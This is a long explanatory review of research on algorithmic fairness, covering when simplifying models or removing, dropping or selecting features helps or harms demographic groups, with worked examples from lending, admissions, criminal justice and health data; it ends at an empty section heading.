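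Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, studied a US online lending platform that uses neither race nor gender. They couldn't see the platform's risk scores, so they trained a model on the same features. It underestimated the risk of lending to Black borrowers and overestimated the risk of lending to women. Adding race and gender would correct both errors, which would disadvantage Black borrowers and benefit women. Coots and colleagues note that adding them would violate fair lending law.

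### The better rule uses group membership

In the essay example, both rules that beat the lottery on efficiency and equity favour disadvantaged applicants over advantaged ones with equally strong essays. Kleinberg and Mullainathan explicitly allow this, and the improved rules in their proof depend on it.

In this example, the two goals conflict if a rule can't use group membership. Disadvantaged applicants wrote a third of the strong essays and 64% of the weak ones. Such a rule can only change the mix of strong and weak essays it selects. Each ten-point increase in the share of strong essays reduces the disadvantaged share by about three points, so the rule can't beat the lottery on both goals.

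Kleinberg and Mullainathan defend using group membership by arguing that the groups may represent geographic or educational disadvantage, which admissions offices often consider already. They add that even where the law forbids using a trait, lawmakers need to know what is lost by banning it. This is a reasonable case for including group membership in the analysis, but a lender or employer who can't legally use it has no guarantee that a better rule is available.

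In *Algorithm Design*, Liang, Lu and Mu (2021) reached a related conclusion using each group's error rate instead of its share of places. In their model, a regulator can ban or blur some of the inputs, and an institution then chooses the most accurate rule it can build from the rest. If group identity is available, any regulator who values accuracy and fairness does worse by banning another input that would change some decisions in the group with the higher error. If group identity isn't available, a regulator who cares enough about fairness may do best by banning the input completely.

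### The true score is rarely known

Kleinberg and Mullainathan assume that the decision-maker knows the true score for every combination of feature values. In practice, builders have to estimate these scores from past cases, and 20 yes-or-no features produce more than a million combinations. Builders often simplify a model because they have too little data to fit a complex one. A minimum leaf size in a decision tree, for example, merges small cells whose averages would be unreliable. Kleinberg and Mullainathan accept this reason for simplifying, but treat the loss of equity as a further disadvantage.

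With limited data, however, chance patterns in small groups may mislead a builder about which applicants to move forward. Moving the wrong disadvantaged applicants forward would still increase their group's share of places, but it would lower efficiency if they overtook applicants with a higher true success rate. The theorem shows what a builder with unlimited data could achieve, and a real builder may get only part of that improvement, or none.

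### A different measure of fairness

In *Trade-Offs between Fairness and Interpretability in Machine Learning*, Agarwal objects that a perfectly accurate rule can score badly on equity. Admitting the 90 applicants with strong essays involves no errors, yet it lowers the disadvantaged share from a half to a third. Agarwal instead measures unfairness as a weighted sum of errors. Rejecting a good disadvantaged applicant counts at least as much as rejecting a good advantaged one, and accepting a bad advantaged applicant at least as much as accepting a bad disadvantaged one. By this measure, admitting the 90 applicants is perfectly fair because it involves no errors.

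Agarwal proved that, even without the disadvantage condition, every non-trivial simplification of the same kind can be improved on both accuracy and this measure of fairness. The result therefore applies more widely, since few real populations are likely to meet that condition exactly. The proof still relies on moving high-scoring disadvantaged applicants forward or low-scoring advantaged ones back, and it still assumes known scores.

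Both theorems also assume that people with the same features have the same true score, regardless of their group. The theorems therefore don't cover the earlier example of finance and mathematics students, where adding group membership helped the minority.

### Linear models and other evidence

The lasso drops features, but the linear model it produces isn't a simplification in Kleinberg and Mullainathan's sense, because the people who receive a given score may have a different average true score. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether their results extend to linear models.

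Langlade, Ferry and colleagues (2025) studied this empirically in *Fairness and Sparsity within Rashomon sets*, using scoring systems, which are linear models with a few whole-number weights. For each limit on the number of weights, they calculated the most extreme selection-rate gaps among the models in the Rashomon set, which is the collection of all models of a given type that are nearly as accurate as the best one.

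One of Langlade and colleagues' datasets covers credit card customers in Taiwan, and the models predict who will default. They allowed each model's error to exceed the best model's by up to a tenth of the gap between the best model's error and that of always predicting the more common outcome. They then subtracted the share of women predicted to default from the share of men. With up to 15 weights, the difference ranged from −21.5 to 12.0 percentage points. With up to nine, it ranged from −12.4 to −0.9, so on average even the model most favourable to women predicted default more often for them than for men.

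Langlade and colleagues describe this disadvantage to women as inevitable at that level of accuracy and simplicity. The evidence is weaker than "inevitable" implies, because the figures are averages over five training samples of 500 people, and the upper end of the range, −0.9, had a standard deviation of 10.8 points between samples. The tighter limit also excluded the models that were worst for women, so it narrowed the range from both ends.

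Here too, which group a model favors can depend on the measure. On US census data, at a looser accuracy limit, all scoring systems with fewer than 20 weights predicted high incomes more often for men than for women, but some of them had a higher true positive rate for women.

Decision trees do meet Kleinberg and Mullainathan's definition of simplicity. *Learning Optimal Fair Decision Trees* (Jo, Aghaei and colleagues, 2022) compared trees with more complex models under the same limit on disparity between groups. The trees were about 4.2 percentage points less accurate than the best complex models. This fits the theorem's claim that simplicity worsens performance even when fairness is held constant.

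A particular simple model can still be fairer than a particular complex one. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) reports that a scoring system predicted reoffending as well as CatBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, and had smaller differences in error rates between groups. Searching among scoring systems within 1% of the best one reduced the largest difference to 5%. *AI Governance for Institutional Readiness in Finance* (2026) cites work by Fuster and colleagues in which a more flexible model for US mortgage lending increased racial disparities in credit.

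Neither finding contradicts the theorem, because a complex model fitted for accuracy need not be the improved rule that Kleinberg and Mullainathan construct. But the findings do show that making a model more complex isn't enough to make it more equitable. *SoK* (2023), a survey of research on fairness, interpretability and privacy, also describes the trade-off between interpretability and fairness in practice as complex and dependent on the data.

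### Whether simple models are easier to audit

Many people favour simple models because they are easier to check for bias, an advantage that Kleinberg and Mullainathan acknowledge but do not model. But simple models may not always be easier to understand. In *It's Just Not That Simple* (2022), Bell, Solano-Kamaiko and colleagues found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability in public-policy applications, and models designed to be interpretable were no more explainable than other models.

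Blattner, Nelson and Spiess (2021), in *Unpacking the Black Box*, asked whether a regulator should insist on simple models or audit complex ones. They built a lending model with more than 500 features from the credit bureau records of over 200,000 borrowers. With no regulation, the lender would be 4.5 percentage points more likely to approve non-minority applicants than minority ones. Restricting the lender to a very simple model reduced this gap by only 1.0 point and made predictions considerably worse.

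They then let the lender keep a complex model, but had the regulator set limits based on a short summary of how it worked. When the summary described the model's average behaviour, the gap fell to 0.9 points. When it focused on the features most closely related to group differences, the gap fell almost to zero, and the model still predicted risk well. The regulator in this exercise had to know what kind of unfairness to look for. In Blattner and colleagues' theory, fully transparent models are still better when simplicity reduces accuracy only slightly, or when the lender's aims are very different from the regulator's.

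## Theory of when removing a feature helps or harms a group

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's theorem supports using more detailed models when the true scores are known. When the available records are limited, incomplete or wrong, removing a feature can help a group, harm it, or help one group while harming another, so neither using every feature nor removing every suspect one works as a general rule.

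### Spurious features and scarce data

A spurious feature, such as the background in a photo of an object, is correlated with the outcome in the data but shouldn't influence the prediction. Khani and Liang (2020) proved in *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* that when a model has more parameters than training examples, removing such a feature can make predictions worse even if the other features determine the outcome.

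The theory assumes that the outcome is an exact linear function of several core features, with no noise. The spurious feature is also an exact linear function of the core features, so it adds no information. The training set has too few examples to determine the coefficients, so many sets of coefficients fit it perfectly, and the model takes the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients.

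In their example, the outcome is 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, and the spurious feature s is z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃. The only training example has z₁ = 1 and zeros for the other two, so the outcome is 2 and s is 1. Without s, the smallest solution is 2z₁, whose sum of squares is 4. With s, the model can use z₁ + s instead, which has a sum of squares of only 2. Writing out s in terms of the core features gives these coefficients:

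| | z₁ | z₂ | z₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| True relationship | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Model without s | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model with s | 2 | 2 | −2 |

The training example contains no information about z₂ or z₃. Using s happens to give the right coefficient for z₂ and the wrong sign for z₃. Suppose one group varies only in z₂, with a mean of zero and a variance of one. Removing s raises its mean squared error from 0 to 4. In a group that varies in the same way but only in z₃, removing s lowers the error from 16 to 4. (Khani and Liang's text states these two effects the wrong way round, but their coefficients and general condition imply the results given here.)

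In general, whether keeping s helps a group depends on how the weight the model learned for s compares with the weight that would best predict that group's outcomes in the directions the training data didn't cover. Keeping s helps the group if the learned weight lies between zero and twice the best one. Because the best weight differs between groups, removing s can help one and harm another. Khani and Liang also proved that balancing the data so that s and the outcome are statistically independent doesn't guarantee that removing s will help.

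The researchers tested the idea on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photos, by training a small neural network on 1,000 labelled examples to predict whether a person was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature was whether the person was wearing earrings. According to a Stanford AI Lab blog post, people wearing earrings are almost five times as likely to be wearing lipstick as not.

| Person is wearing | Share of photos | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
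|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| Everyone | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the feature lowered overall accuracy by one point but raised the smallest group's accuracy by almost 26 points. A builder who judged features by average error would have kept the feature. The groups are partly defined by the outcome, so a builder couldn't sort new photos into them and choose a model for each.

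In a second test, Khani and Liang removed 17 identity terms, such as "gay", from online comments before predicting which were toxic. Overall accuracy fell from 90.1% to 89.0%. The largest accuracy gap between terms fell from 70.1 to 28.4 points for toxic comments, and from 20.5 to 1.8 for non-toxic ones. But for comments containing "gay", accuracy fell by 40 points on toxic ones and rose by 19 points on non-toxic ones. Whether that is an improvement depends on whether missing abuse does more damage than wrongly flagging harmless comments.

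Removing one spurious feature can also make a model depend more on another. A lipstick model that used both hair colour and earrings was 37.0% accurate for people wearing only earrings. Without hair colour, its accuracy for them fell to 33.3%.

More training data reduces all these effects because it leaves fewer directions unobserved. Unlabelled data can also help. Khani and Liang used the model with the earrings feature to label 50,000 more photos, then trained a second model on those labels without the feature. The second model's overall accuracy was 83.2%, almost as high as the first model's, and it kept nearly all of the gain for people wearing only earrings.

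### Many weak features that point the same way

Removing a feature can also be the better choice when data is scarce. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (Leino, Black and colleagues, 2018) studies models that predict one class more often than it occurs. If 50% of cases belong to a class and the model assigns 60% to it, the bias by the paper's definition is 10 percentage points.

Some of this bias can't be removed without losing accuracy. Suppose 75% of cases belong to one class, and the features separate the two classes by half a standard deviation. If the features are independent and normally distributed, as Leino and colleagues assume, the most accurate possible classifier assigns about 99% of cases to the larger class.

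The avoidable part comes from weak features, which each predict the outcome only slightly. When data is limited, gradient descent, the usual method of training neural networks, tends to give weak features too much weight. If more of them point towards one class than the other, the errors add up and the model over-predicts that class. In one simulation with equally common classes, almost all of 1,000 weak features pointed towards the same class, and the model over-predicted it by 24.1 points. The problem shrinks as the training set grows, and some other training methods produce much less of it.

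Leino and colleagues' more successful remedy keeps only the features with the most influence towards each class, with the number chosen to minimise the bias without lowering accuracy on the training data. They applied it to a deep network that predicted which CelebA photos were labelled "attractive", treating the outputs of the second-to-last layer as the features. The bias fell from 7.7 points to 0.2, and accuracy rose from 79.6% to 79.9%. On a prostate dataset, the bias fell from 47.3 points to 10.0, and accuracy rose from 52.7% to 90.2%.

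A sparsity penalty was less reliable. On the *colon* dataset, in which 64.5% of cases belong to the larger class, the penalty raised the bias from 23.1 to 35.5 points and accuracy from 58.5% to 64.5%. These figures mean that the penalised model assigned every case to the larger class.

Leino and colleagues studied over-prediction of a class and didn't compare demographic groups. Over-prediction can hurt a group whose members belong more often to the under-predicted class, but correcting it doesn't guarantee equal error rates across groups. Like the lasso, the remedy could also discard a feature that matters only to a minority, because it ranks features by average influence across everyone.

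### Features that are informative for only one group

The harms described so far come from how a model learns from limited data. Haider, Clifton and Zhou showed in *Unfair AI* that groups can get unequal outcomes even from the most accurate model possible, trained on balanced data with correct labels.

In their example, a college predicts which applicants will succeed. The advantaged and disadvantaged groups are the same size and have the same success rate. Test scores predict success only in the advantaged group, and school grades only in the disadvantaged group. The model can't use group membership. When the two features are equally informative, the groups have nearly equal selection rates.

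Haider and colleagues then made grades noisier, with a standard deviation of 5 compared with 2 for test scores, but kept the average gap between successful and unsuccessful applicants at 10 points for both features. The pooled model therefore gives test scores more weight, although they are pure noise for disadvantaged applicants. With weaker evidence about those applicants, the model relies more on the overall success rate, so it rejects too many of them when success is rare and accepts too many when it is common.

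In simulations with 10,000 applicants, a quarter of whom would succeed, the model selected 21.1% of the advantaged group and 15.4% of the disadvantaged group. When three-quarters would succeed, it selected 78.3% and 85.6%, respectively. But in the second case it also accepted 61.3% of the disadvantaged applicants who would fail, compared with 13.6% in the advantaged group. Haider and colleagues compare this with for-profit colleges that admit students who later drop out in debt.

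Using a separate model for each group would narrow the gap in selection rates but not close it. On the same assumptions, when a quarter of applicants would succeed, the best model for each group would select about 25.0% of the advantaged group and 21.4% of the disadvantaged group. This would reduce the gap from 5.7 points to 3.6. The remaining gap exists because the only feature available for the disadvantaged group is noisy. Removing test scores would make predictions for the advantaged group useless. A better feature for the disadvantaged group would help more, and Haider and colleagues recommend involving the people affected in the search for one.

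Their evidence that real features differ this much is weaker. In the COMPAS data on criminal defendants, a model using only the number of juvenile felonies was 61.3% accurate for white defendants and 50.0% for Black defendants. But the share who did not reoffend differed by 14 points between these groups, so a rule that ignored the feature and predicted that nobody would reoffend would have an accuracy gap just as large.

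### Records that are missing for one group

A feature can also be less informative in one group because its records are incomplete. US government agencies often hold medical records for people on Medicaid but not for people with private insurance. A privately insured parent who has had mental health treatment may appear in the data with zero treatments, like a parent who has had none.

Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, modelled under-reporting by multiplying each true feature value by 1 or 0. A 0 erases the value, and its probability differs between groups. They assumed that the true outcome is a linear function of the true features and that the model selects the people with the highest predicted risk.

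Under-reporting shrinks the feature's coefficient and shifts weight to features correlated with it. It also distorts the inputs for new predictions. If all the true effects and correlations are positive, the group with more missing records will have too few people above a high cutoff, because its predictions are closer to the average. The reverse can happen when some are negative, but Akpinar and colleagues think this is uncommon in practice.

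Standard methods for missing data assume that the builder knows which values are missing. Here a zero may be true or false, and each of the usual remedies fails for a different reason:

- Imputation replaces missing values with plausible ones. Applied to every zero in the COMPAS count of prior offences, it also gave offences to people who had none, and the model then selected too many people from the under-reported group.
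- Dropping every record with a zero can recover the correct coefficients. But the model still has to make predictions from under-reported data, and it can no longer compensate by giving more weight to correlated features. In the COMPAS test, this increased the disparity.
- Dropping the feature removes real differences as well as false ones. In US census data, women worked an average of 35.4 hours a week and men 40.1. A model that predicted income without this feature placed too many women in the high-income group.

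Akpinar and colleagues propose correcting both fitting and prediction. They first adjust the fitting objective to recover the true coefficients, using an estimate of how often true values are reported. At prediction time, they replace each zero with the average true value among people with a recorded zero. Suppose half of a group had no treatments, half had four, and the records capture only half of the people treated. Zeros then appear for 75% of the group, and a third of those people actually had four treatments, so each zero is replaced with 1.33. In the COMPAS test, these corrections reduced the disparity considerably with no visible loss of accuracy. The corrections depend on a good estimate of the reporting rate, and the method of estimating it assumes that records go missing at random within each group.

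In the child-welfare experiment, Akpinar and colleagues used real records of newborns from a US county to build a model resembling Hello Baby, a programme in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, that offers voluntary support to families. The model predicted whether child protective services would remove a baby from its family within three years. When they set the behavioural health features to zero for families not on Medicaid, the model selected Medicaid families about 10% more often than before. Many of the privately insured families' records were probably missing already, so the full effect of under-reporting may be larger.

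Removing the behavioural health features altogether reversed the disparity between Medicaid and other families. It also led the model to select Black families significantly more often when it selected fewer than about 7% of all families. Selection in this programme brings an offer of help, so being selected more often could be an advantage, but it would be a burden if the model were used to start investigations.

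### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Sometimes the outcome that the model learns to predict is itself distorted, as when arrests stand in for crimes. Researchers call this label bias. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2024) showed that it can make a predictive feature harmful.

In the main example, the neighbourhood has little effect on crime, but heavier policing makes arrest more likely. If two people have the same number of past arrests, the one from the heavily policed area has probably committed fewer crimes, because each crime there is more likely to lead to arrest. That person is therefore less likely to offend again, but more likely to be arrested again. A model trained on arrests raises the risk score for people from that area, when it should lower their score to reflect their risk of reoffending.

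Formulas in the supplement to Zanger-Tishler and colleagues' paper let us calculate the effect. This example assumes that every variable has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and that the neighbourhood has no effect on crime. It also assumes that policing and crime each have an effect of 0.4 on arrests, and that the correlation between past and future crime is 0.4.

| Features used | Mean squared error for arrests | Mean squared error for crime |
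|---|---|---|
| None (predict the average for everyone) | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Past arrests | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Past arrests and neighbourhood | 0.84 | 1.14 |

Adding the neighbourhood improves the prediction of arrests but makes the prediction of crime worse than using no features at all. Because cross-validation measures error against recorded arrests, it would select the model that includes the neighbourhood.

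Zanger-Tishler and colleagues proved a general version of this result. Leaving a feature out gives better predictions of the true outcome if the feature enters the model linearly and its correlations with the recorded outcome and the true outcome have opposite signs after accounting for the other features. Error in the recorded outcome alone doesn't justify removing a feature, because adding features still helps on average when the error is random noise unrelated to any of them.

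Model builders seldom observe the true outcome, so they can't calculate its correlation with the feature. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues faced this problem with 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They simulated future crime under a range of assumptions, but couldn't tell from the data which one was true. Leaving out the neighbourhood was better if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to offend than others of the same age and arrest record, while keeping it was better if they were sufficiently more likely to offend.

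A medical dataset allowed a more direct test, because it recorded both spending and illness. The models predicted future medical costs to choose patients for a programme of extra care. One model used 150 features, and the other used 128, leaving out past spending and demographic traits. At every programme size, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who went on to have at least three chronic diseases. The public version of the data is synthetic but designed to resemble the original records.

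Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, argue that dropping the feature isn't the best response if the builder understands the error in the recorded outcome. They model the true outcome and the recording process separately. For example, doctors may diagnose diabetes in people without health insurance only when their symptoms are more severe, so insurance status can help correct for missed diagnoses. Where dropping a feature improves accuracy, their approach can improve it further. It needs strong outside knowledge of how the errors arise, and without that it can only show how much the predictions depend on the assumptions.

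Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, offer a way to choose features when that knowledge is missing. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme and treated the admissions officers' scores as the truth. They then biased these scores by adding points for men and subtracting them for women. One model used about 1,000 features, most of them numbers a language model computed from the application text. These numbers revealed the applicant's gender almost perfectly. When the average bias reached 2.5 points in each direction, on a scale from 4 to 20, almost no women remained among the top 20% of applicants.

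A second model used 396 features that admissions staff considered relevant, such as grades in particular courses and the strength of recommendation letters. The share of women it selected stayed stable even under heavy bias. As the theory predicts, a model using both sets of features predicted the biased scores better than the model using the 396 alone, but predicted the original scores worse. The test favours the staff's features because the officers' scores served as the truth. Isley and colleagues warn that biased scores can still distort the weights on legitimate features. For instance, if women do more public service, a model may give it too little weight.

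### The condition that decides each case

A builder can check some of these conditions with the data already in hand, while others require outside information.

| Problem | What decides whether to remove the feature | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Spurious feature, with more parameters than examples | Whether the weight learned from the training data suits each group's unobserved variation | Compare accuracy by group, with and without the feature, on new cases |
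| Many weak features | Whether most point towards one class and training has given them too much weight | Compare predicted and actual class shares on new cases |
| Feature informative in only one group | Whether the other group has an equally informative feature; if not, adding one helps more than removal | Fit a separate model to each group and compare their accuracy |
| Values missing more often in one group | Whether the feature also carries real differences between groups, which removal would erase | Estimate each group's reporting rate, ideally from outside records |
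| Distorted outcome | Whether the feature's correlations with the recorded and true outcomes have opposite signs, given the other features | Collect true outcomes for a sample, or test a range of plausible assumptions |

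## Experiments on adding and dropping features

Few model builders know which of these conditions applies to their own data, so several research teams have looked for general rules. They trained models with more or fewer features on public datasets and measured the gap between groups. An influential early study concluded that more features make a model fairer, but later work has narrowed that claim considerably.

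### The case for more features

Zhang and Harman's *"Ignorance and Prejudice" in Software Fairness* (2021) found that adding features improved fairness by an average of 38%. It also improved accuracy, contrary to the common belief that fairer models must be less accurate. Adding training records didn't improve fairness, and could reduce it when the model had too few features.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* (2018) tracked each group's error as the training set grew and found that the errors followed inverse power laws, which fall steeply at first and then flatten out. Two groups' errors can flatten out at different levels, so adding records can widen the gap between them even as both errors fall. In an invented example, going from 1,000 to 10,000 records cuts the majority's error from 18% to 12% and the minority's from 26% to 24%, which widens the gap from 8 points to 12. If the minority's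 error is high because the features carry little information about its members, only a better feature will lower it much further.

*Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?* argues that collecting more records or more predictive features can improve both accuracy and fairness. This is a more optimistic view of data than Zhang and Harman's, but the two are compatible if extra records help only while a group's error is still falling.

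*Navigating Ensemble Configurations for Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) also suggests that repairing an unfair dataset may require more features, not only more records. It conjectures that the most predictive features in its data were highly correlated with sensitive attributes, and advises builders to look for new features that aren't. This may be hard if the features that improve accuracy most are also the strongest proxies for those attributes.

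### Whether the model already uses the sensitive attribute

In *Less Is More* (2025), Meng and colleagues challenged Zhang and Harman's result by excluding the sensitive attributes from the experiments.

Suppose that men and women apply for a loan in equal numbers, and that 60% of the men and 40% of the women would repay. A model that uses only sex approves every man and no women. Its EOD, the gap between men and women in the share of good borrowers it approves, is 100 points. If the model also gets a credit test that correctly classifies 80% of good borrowers and 80% of bad ones of either sex, it is most accurate when it follows the test. It then approves 80% of the good borrowers in each group, and the EOD falls to zero.

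If the model starts with no features instead, it treats everyone alike, so the EOD is already zero. Adding the same test makes the model much more accurate but leaves the EOD unchanged, which suggests that the test's apparent benefit to the EOD came entirely from displacing sex as a feature.

The starting point also matters on real datasets. *Leveraging Labeled and Unlabeled Data for Consistent Fair Binary Classification* (2019) tested models on five datasets, including the common benchmarks COMPAS, Adult (US census records) and German Credit. Models that didn't use the sensitive attribute were generally less accurate but fairer than models that did. For example, a linear model without it was 78% accurate on Adult with an EOD of 9 points, and 72% accurate on COMPAS with an EOD of 12. An experiment that keeps the sensitive attribute in every feature set will therefore tend to start with a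 larger gap, which gives extra features more room to reduce it.

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, offer a way to reconcile the conflicting results. They assume that the scores are right on average, so that 70% of the people with a score of 0.7 have the predicted outcome. They then measure two kinds of unfairness:

- Miscalibration is the difference in actual outcomes between groups among people with the same score.
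- Imbalance is the difference in average scores between groups among people with the same outcome.

Each is a weighted sum, with the largest weights where there are many people and both groups are well represented. When the outcome is yes or no, Elzayn and Goldin proved that

miscalibration + imbalance = mean squared error × (group's share of people with the outcome − its share of people without it)

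The last term depends on the population, not the model. In the loan example, men make up 60% of good borrowers and 40% of bad ones, so the term is 0.2. The total unfairness is then a fifth of the mean squared error, whichever features the model uses.

| Features | Correct decisions | EOD (points) | Mean squared error | Miscalibration | Imbalance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 0 | 0.250 | 0.050 | 0 |
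| Sex | 60% | 100 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.048 |
| Test | 80% | 0 | 0.160 | 0.032 | 0 |
| Sex and test | 80% | 0 | 0.156 | 0 | 0.031 |

Adding the test cuts the total by just over a third, whether or not the model uses sex. Adding sex hardly changes the total but shifts all of it from miscalibration to imbalance. A researcher who measured only imbalance would therefore conclude that adding sex makes the model less fair, while one who measured only miscalibration would conclude that it makes the model fairer.

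Elzayn and Goldin also ran the experiment on four real datasets with four types of model, leaving out the sensitive attribute and adding the other features one at a time. Total unfairness fell fairly steadily as they added features, but its components shifted and sometimes changed sign. This supports a weaker version of Zhang and Harman's claim, in which more features reduce unfairness overall but may still increase the kind that a particular study measures.

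Even this version depends on the model becoming more accurate as features are added, which isn't guaranteed. *Auditing LLMs for Algorithmic Fairness in Casenote-Augmented Tabular Prediction* (2026) gave a language model summaries of case notes and the most important feature from each person's record, then added up to ten more features in order of importance. Adding features didn't reliably improve fairness, and some combinations widened the gaps between subgroups. The language model wasn't trained on the dataset, so it couldn't learn from it how much weight to give each feature.

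### What standard selection tools do

A builder who wants fewer features will often use a ready-made filter. Scikit-learn, the Python library, includes three that researchers have tested for fairness. SelectKBest scores each feature separately and keeps a fixed number with the highest scores. SelectPercentile does the same with a fixed percentage. SelectFpr keeps every feature whose association with the outcome is statistically significant, however many there are. (The "Fpr" refers to the risk of keeping a useless feature, and has nothing to do with false positives in the model's predictions.)

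In *Fair Preprocessing*, Biswas and Rajan (2021) measured the effect of such steps in 37 pipelines, most of them from Kaggle, a website where people share models and datasets. They removed one step at a time, retrained the model, and counted the people in each group whose prediction changed. They repeated each test ten times and used four measures of fairness: the selection-rate gap, EOD, the average of the gaps in true and false positive rates, and the sum of the gaps in false positive and false negative rates.

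One pipeline predicted credit risk on the German Credit dataset with a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees. It used SelectKBest to choose six features and another tool to compress the features into two new ones. The model predicted good credit more often for men by 11.7 percentage points without these steps, and more often for women by 0.5 points with them. SelectKBest helped narrow the gap by switching the predictions for 3.6% of men and 1.1% of women from good credit to bad, which left both groups worse off.

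The two German Credit pipelines that combined these steps were also poor models, with accuracies of 64% and 66%. About 70% of the people in the dataset are good credit risks, so a lender who approved everyone would have made fewer mistakes.

Biswas and Rajan then applied the three filters to four datasets (German Credit, Adult, COMPAS and Bank Marketing), using five types of classifier. SelectKBest and SelectPercentile often made predictions less fair on every dataset except COMPAS, while SelectFpr had little or no effect. They attribute the difference to the fact that SelectFpr removes fewer features.

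This explanation is plausible, but it also means that SelectFpr may look fair because it drops very few features. The Adult training set had about 23,000 records. At that size, a correlation of 0.013 is significant at the usual 5% level, so the filter will keep almost any feature. With the 700 training records in German Credit, the correlation has to reach about 0.07.

Lighter pruning can also preserve subgroup patterns. As in the lasso example, a filter based on statistical significance can keep a feature that matters for a minority when a ranking filter would drop it.

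### Testing the rules on neighbouring datasets

A rule based on a few datasets might fail on a slightly different one. Monjezi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of Fairness Practices*, built a tool that searches for such failures. It starts from a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. Algorithms that infer these graphs from data often can't determine the direction of every arrow. For the Adult dataset, one algorithm left two arrows undecided, which allows up to four graphs. In one, sex influences occupation, while in another that arrow is reversed, which Monjezi and colleagues interpret as occupation shaping how society perceives gender.

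The tool then works in four steps:

1. It fits a set of equations to each graph to estimate the strength of every arrow, and produces 1,000 versions with slightly different strengths.
2. It generates artificial records from these versions and discards any that are too far from the real ones.
3. It trains a model on the artificial records with and without the rule it is testing, and calculates the change in EOD.
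4. It searches for two graphs in which the rule has conflicting effects. If it finds them, the rule isn't robust.

Monjezi and colleagues first dropped up to three features at random from a logistic regression on Adult. In the graph where sex influences occupation, dropping working hours and marital status raised the EOD by 15 points, while dropping education, relationship and age lowered it by up to 13. With that arrow reversed, every combination they dropped lowered the EOD, by up to 13 points.

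They then tested the three filters and the removal of the sensitive attribute on six datasets. The first number in each cell of the table is the percentage-point change in EOD on the original data, and a positive number means a wider gap. The numbers in brackets are the changes for logistic regression in the two most contrasting graphs the search found.

| Dataset | SelectKBest | SelectFpr | SelectPercentile | Sensitive attribute removed |
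|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0 (−8, +23) | 0 (−1, +10) | −2 (−44, +29) | −9 (−47, −1) |
| COMPAS | +5 (−4, +6) | +4 (−3, +5) | +4 (−7, +8) | −5 (−12, −2) |
| Bank Marketing | +3 (−1, +29) | 0 (−1, +6) | +3 (−6, +96) | −3 (−36, 0) |
| Law School | +2 (−3, +5) | +2 (0, 0) | +2 (−2, +6) | −3 (−10, −4) |
| Student | −2 (−2, +1) | 0 (−2, +3) | 0 (−3, +2) | −2 (−5, −2) |
| Heart Disease | +4 (−14, +10) | 0 (−14, +10) | +4 (−33, +6) | +5 (−55, −18) |

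On the original data, the results broadly agree with Biswas and Rajan's, but the effects are small. SelectKBest widened the gap on four of the six datasets, never by more than 5 points, and SelectFpr had no effect on four. Across the artificial datasets, SelectFpr was the most stable of the three filters. Monjezi and colleagues call it comparatively robust, although they report that it consistently made predictions less fair on Adult. The effects were usually much smaller with decision trees and support vector machines. For those classifiers, SelectKBest changed the EOD by between −3 and +6 points, SelectFpr by between −2 and +6, and SelectPercentile by between −10 and +15.

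SelectPercentile may have had the largest effects simply because it removed the most features. By default it keeps the top 10%, which would leave only one or two of the 4 to 17 features in these datasets. Monjezi and colleagues let SelectKBest drop at most half of the features.

Some of the largest reductions in EOD came from models that could barely predict who was a high earner. SelectPercentile lowered the EOD on Adult by 44 points but also cut the F1 score by 0.50. This score runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and is usually right when it predicts one. Removing sex lowered the EOD by 47 points and the F1 score by 0.65. A model that identifies no high earners at all has an EOD of zero, so these reductions don't mean that women received better predictions. Both F1 losses also far exceed the 0.05 limit that Monjezi and colleagues set for their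 experiments.

Several figures in the paper's text differ from those in its results table, so the exact sizes of the changes are uncertain. For removing sex from Adult, the text gives a fall of 13 points in one graph and a rise of 9 in the other. In the table, removing sex never widens the gap for logistic regression, and widens it by at most 6 points for the other two types of model. For SelectPercentile on Bank Marketing, the text gives a rise of 15 and a fall of 36, while the table gives a rise of 96 and a fall of 6.

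The causal interpretation is also doubtful. Two graphs are equivalent when data alone can't distinguish them, so both could generate the same records if their equations were flexible enough. A predictive model depends only on the records, so dropping a feature would then have the same effect in both. The differences that Monjezi and colleagues found must come from their simplified equations, the varying strengths of the arrows, or chance. The algorithm that produced the two Adult graphs generated records that were too far from the real data 54% of the time on average. In three cells of the table, the change on the original data falls outside the range between the changes on the two graphs' data. On Heart Disease, for example, removing sex widened the gap by 5 points in the real data but narrowed it by at least 18 points in both artificial datasets.

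The experiment is more convincing as a stress test. It shows that moderate changes to a dataset can reverse the effect of a selection rule, but because it searched for extreme cases, it can't show how often this happens. Monjezi and colleagues found further reversals when they changed how common the predicted outcome was. On Adult, SelectKBest then changed the EOD by between −27 and +6 points, while SelectFpr changed it by between −1 and +2. With the same tool, they found no hyperparameter that was fair or unfair in every graph.

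### Limits of the datasets and measures

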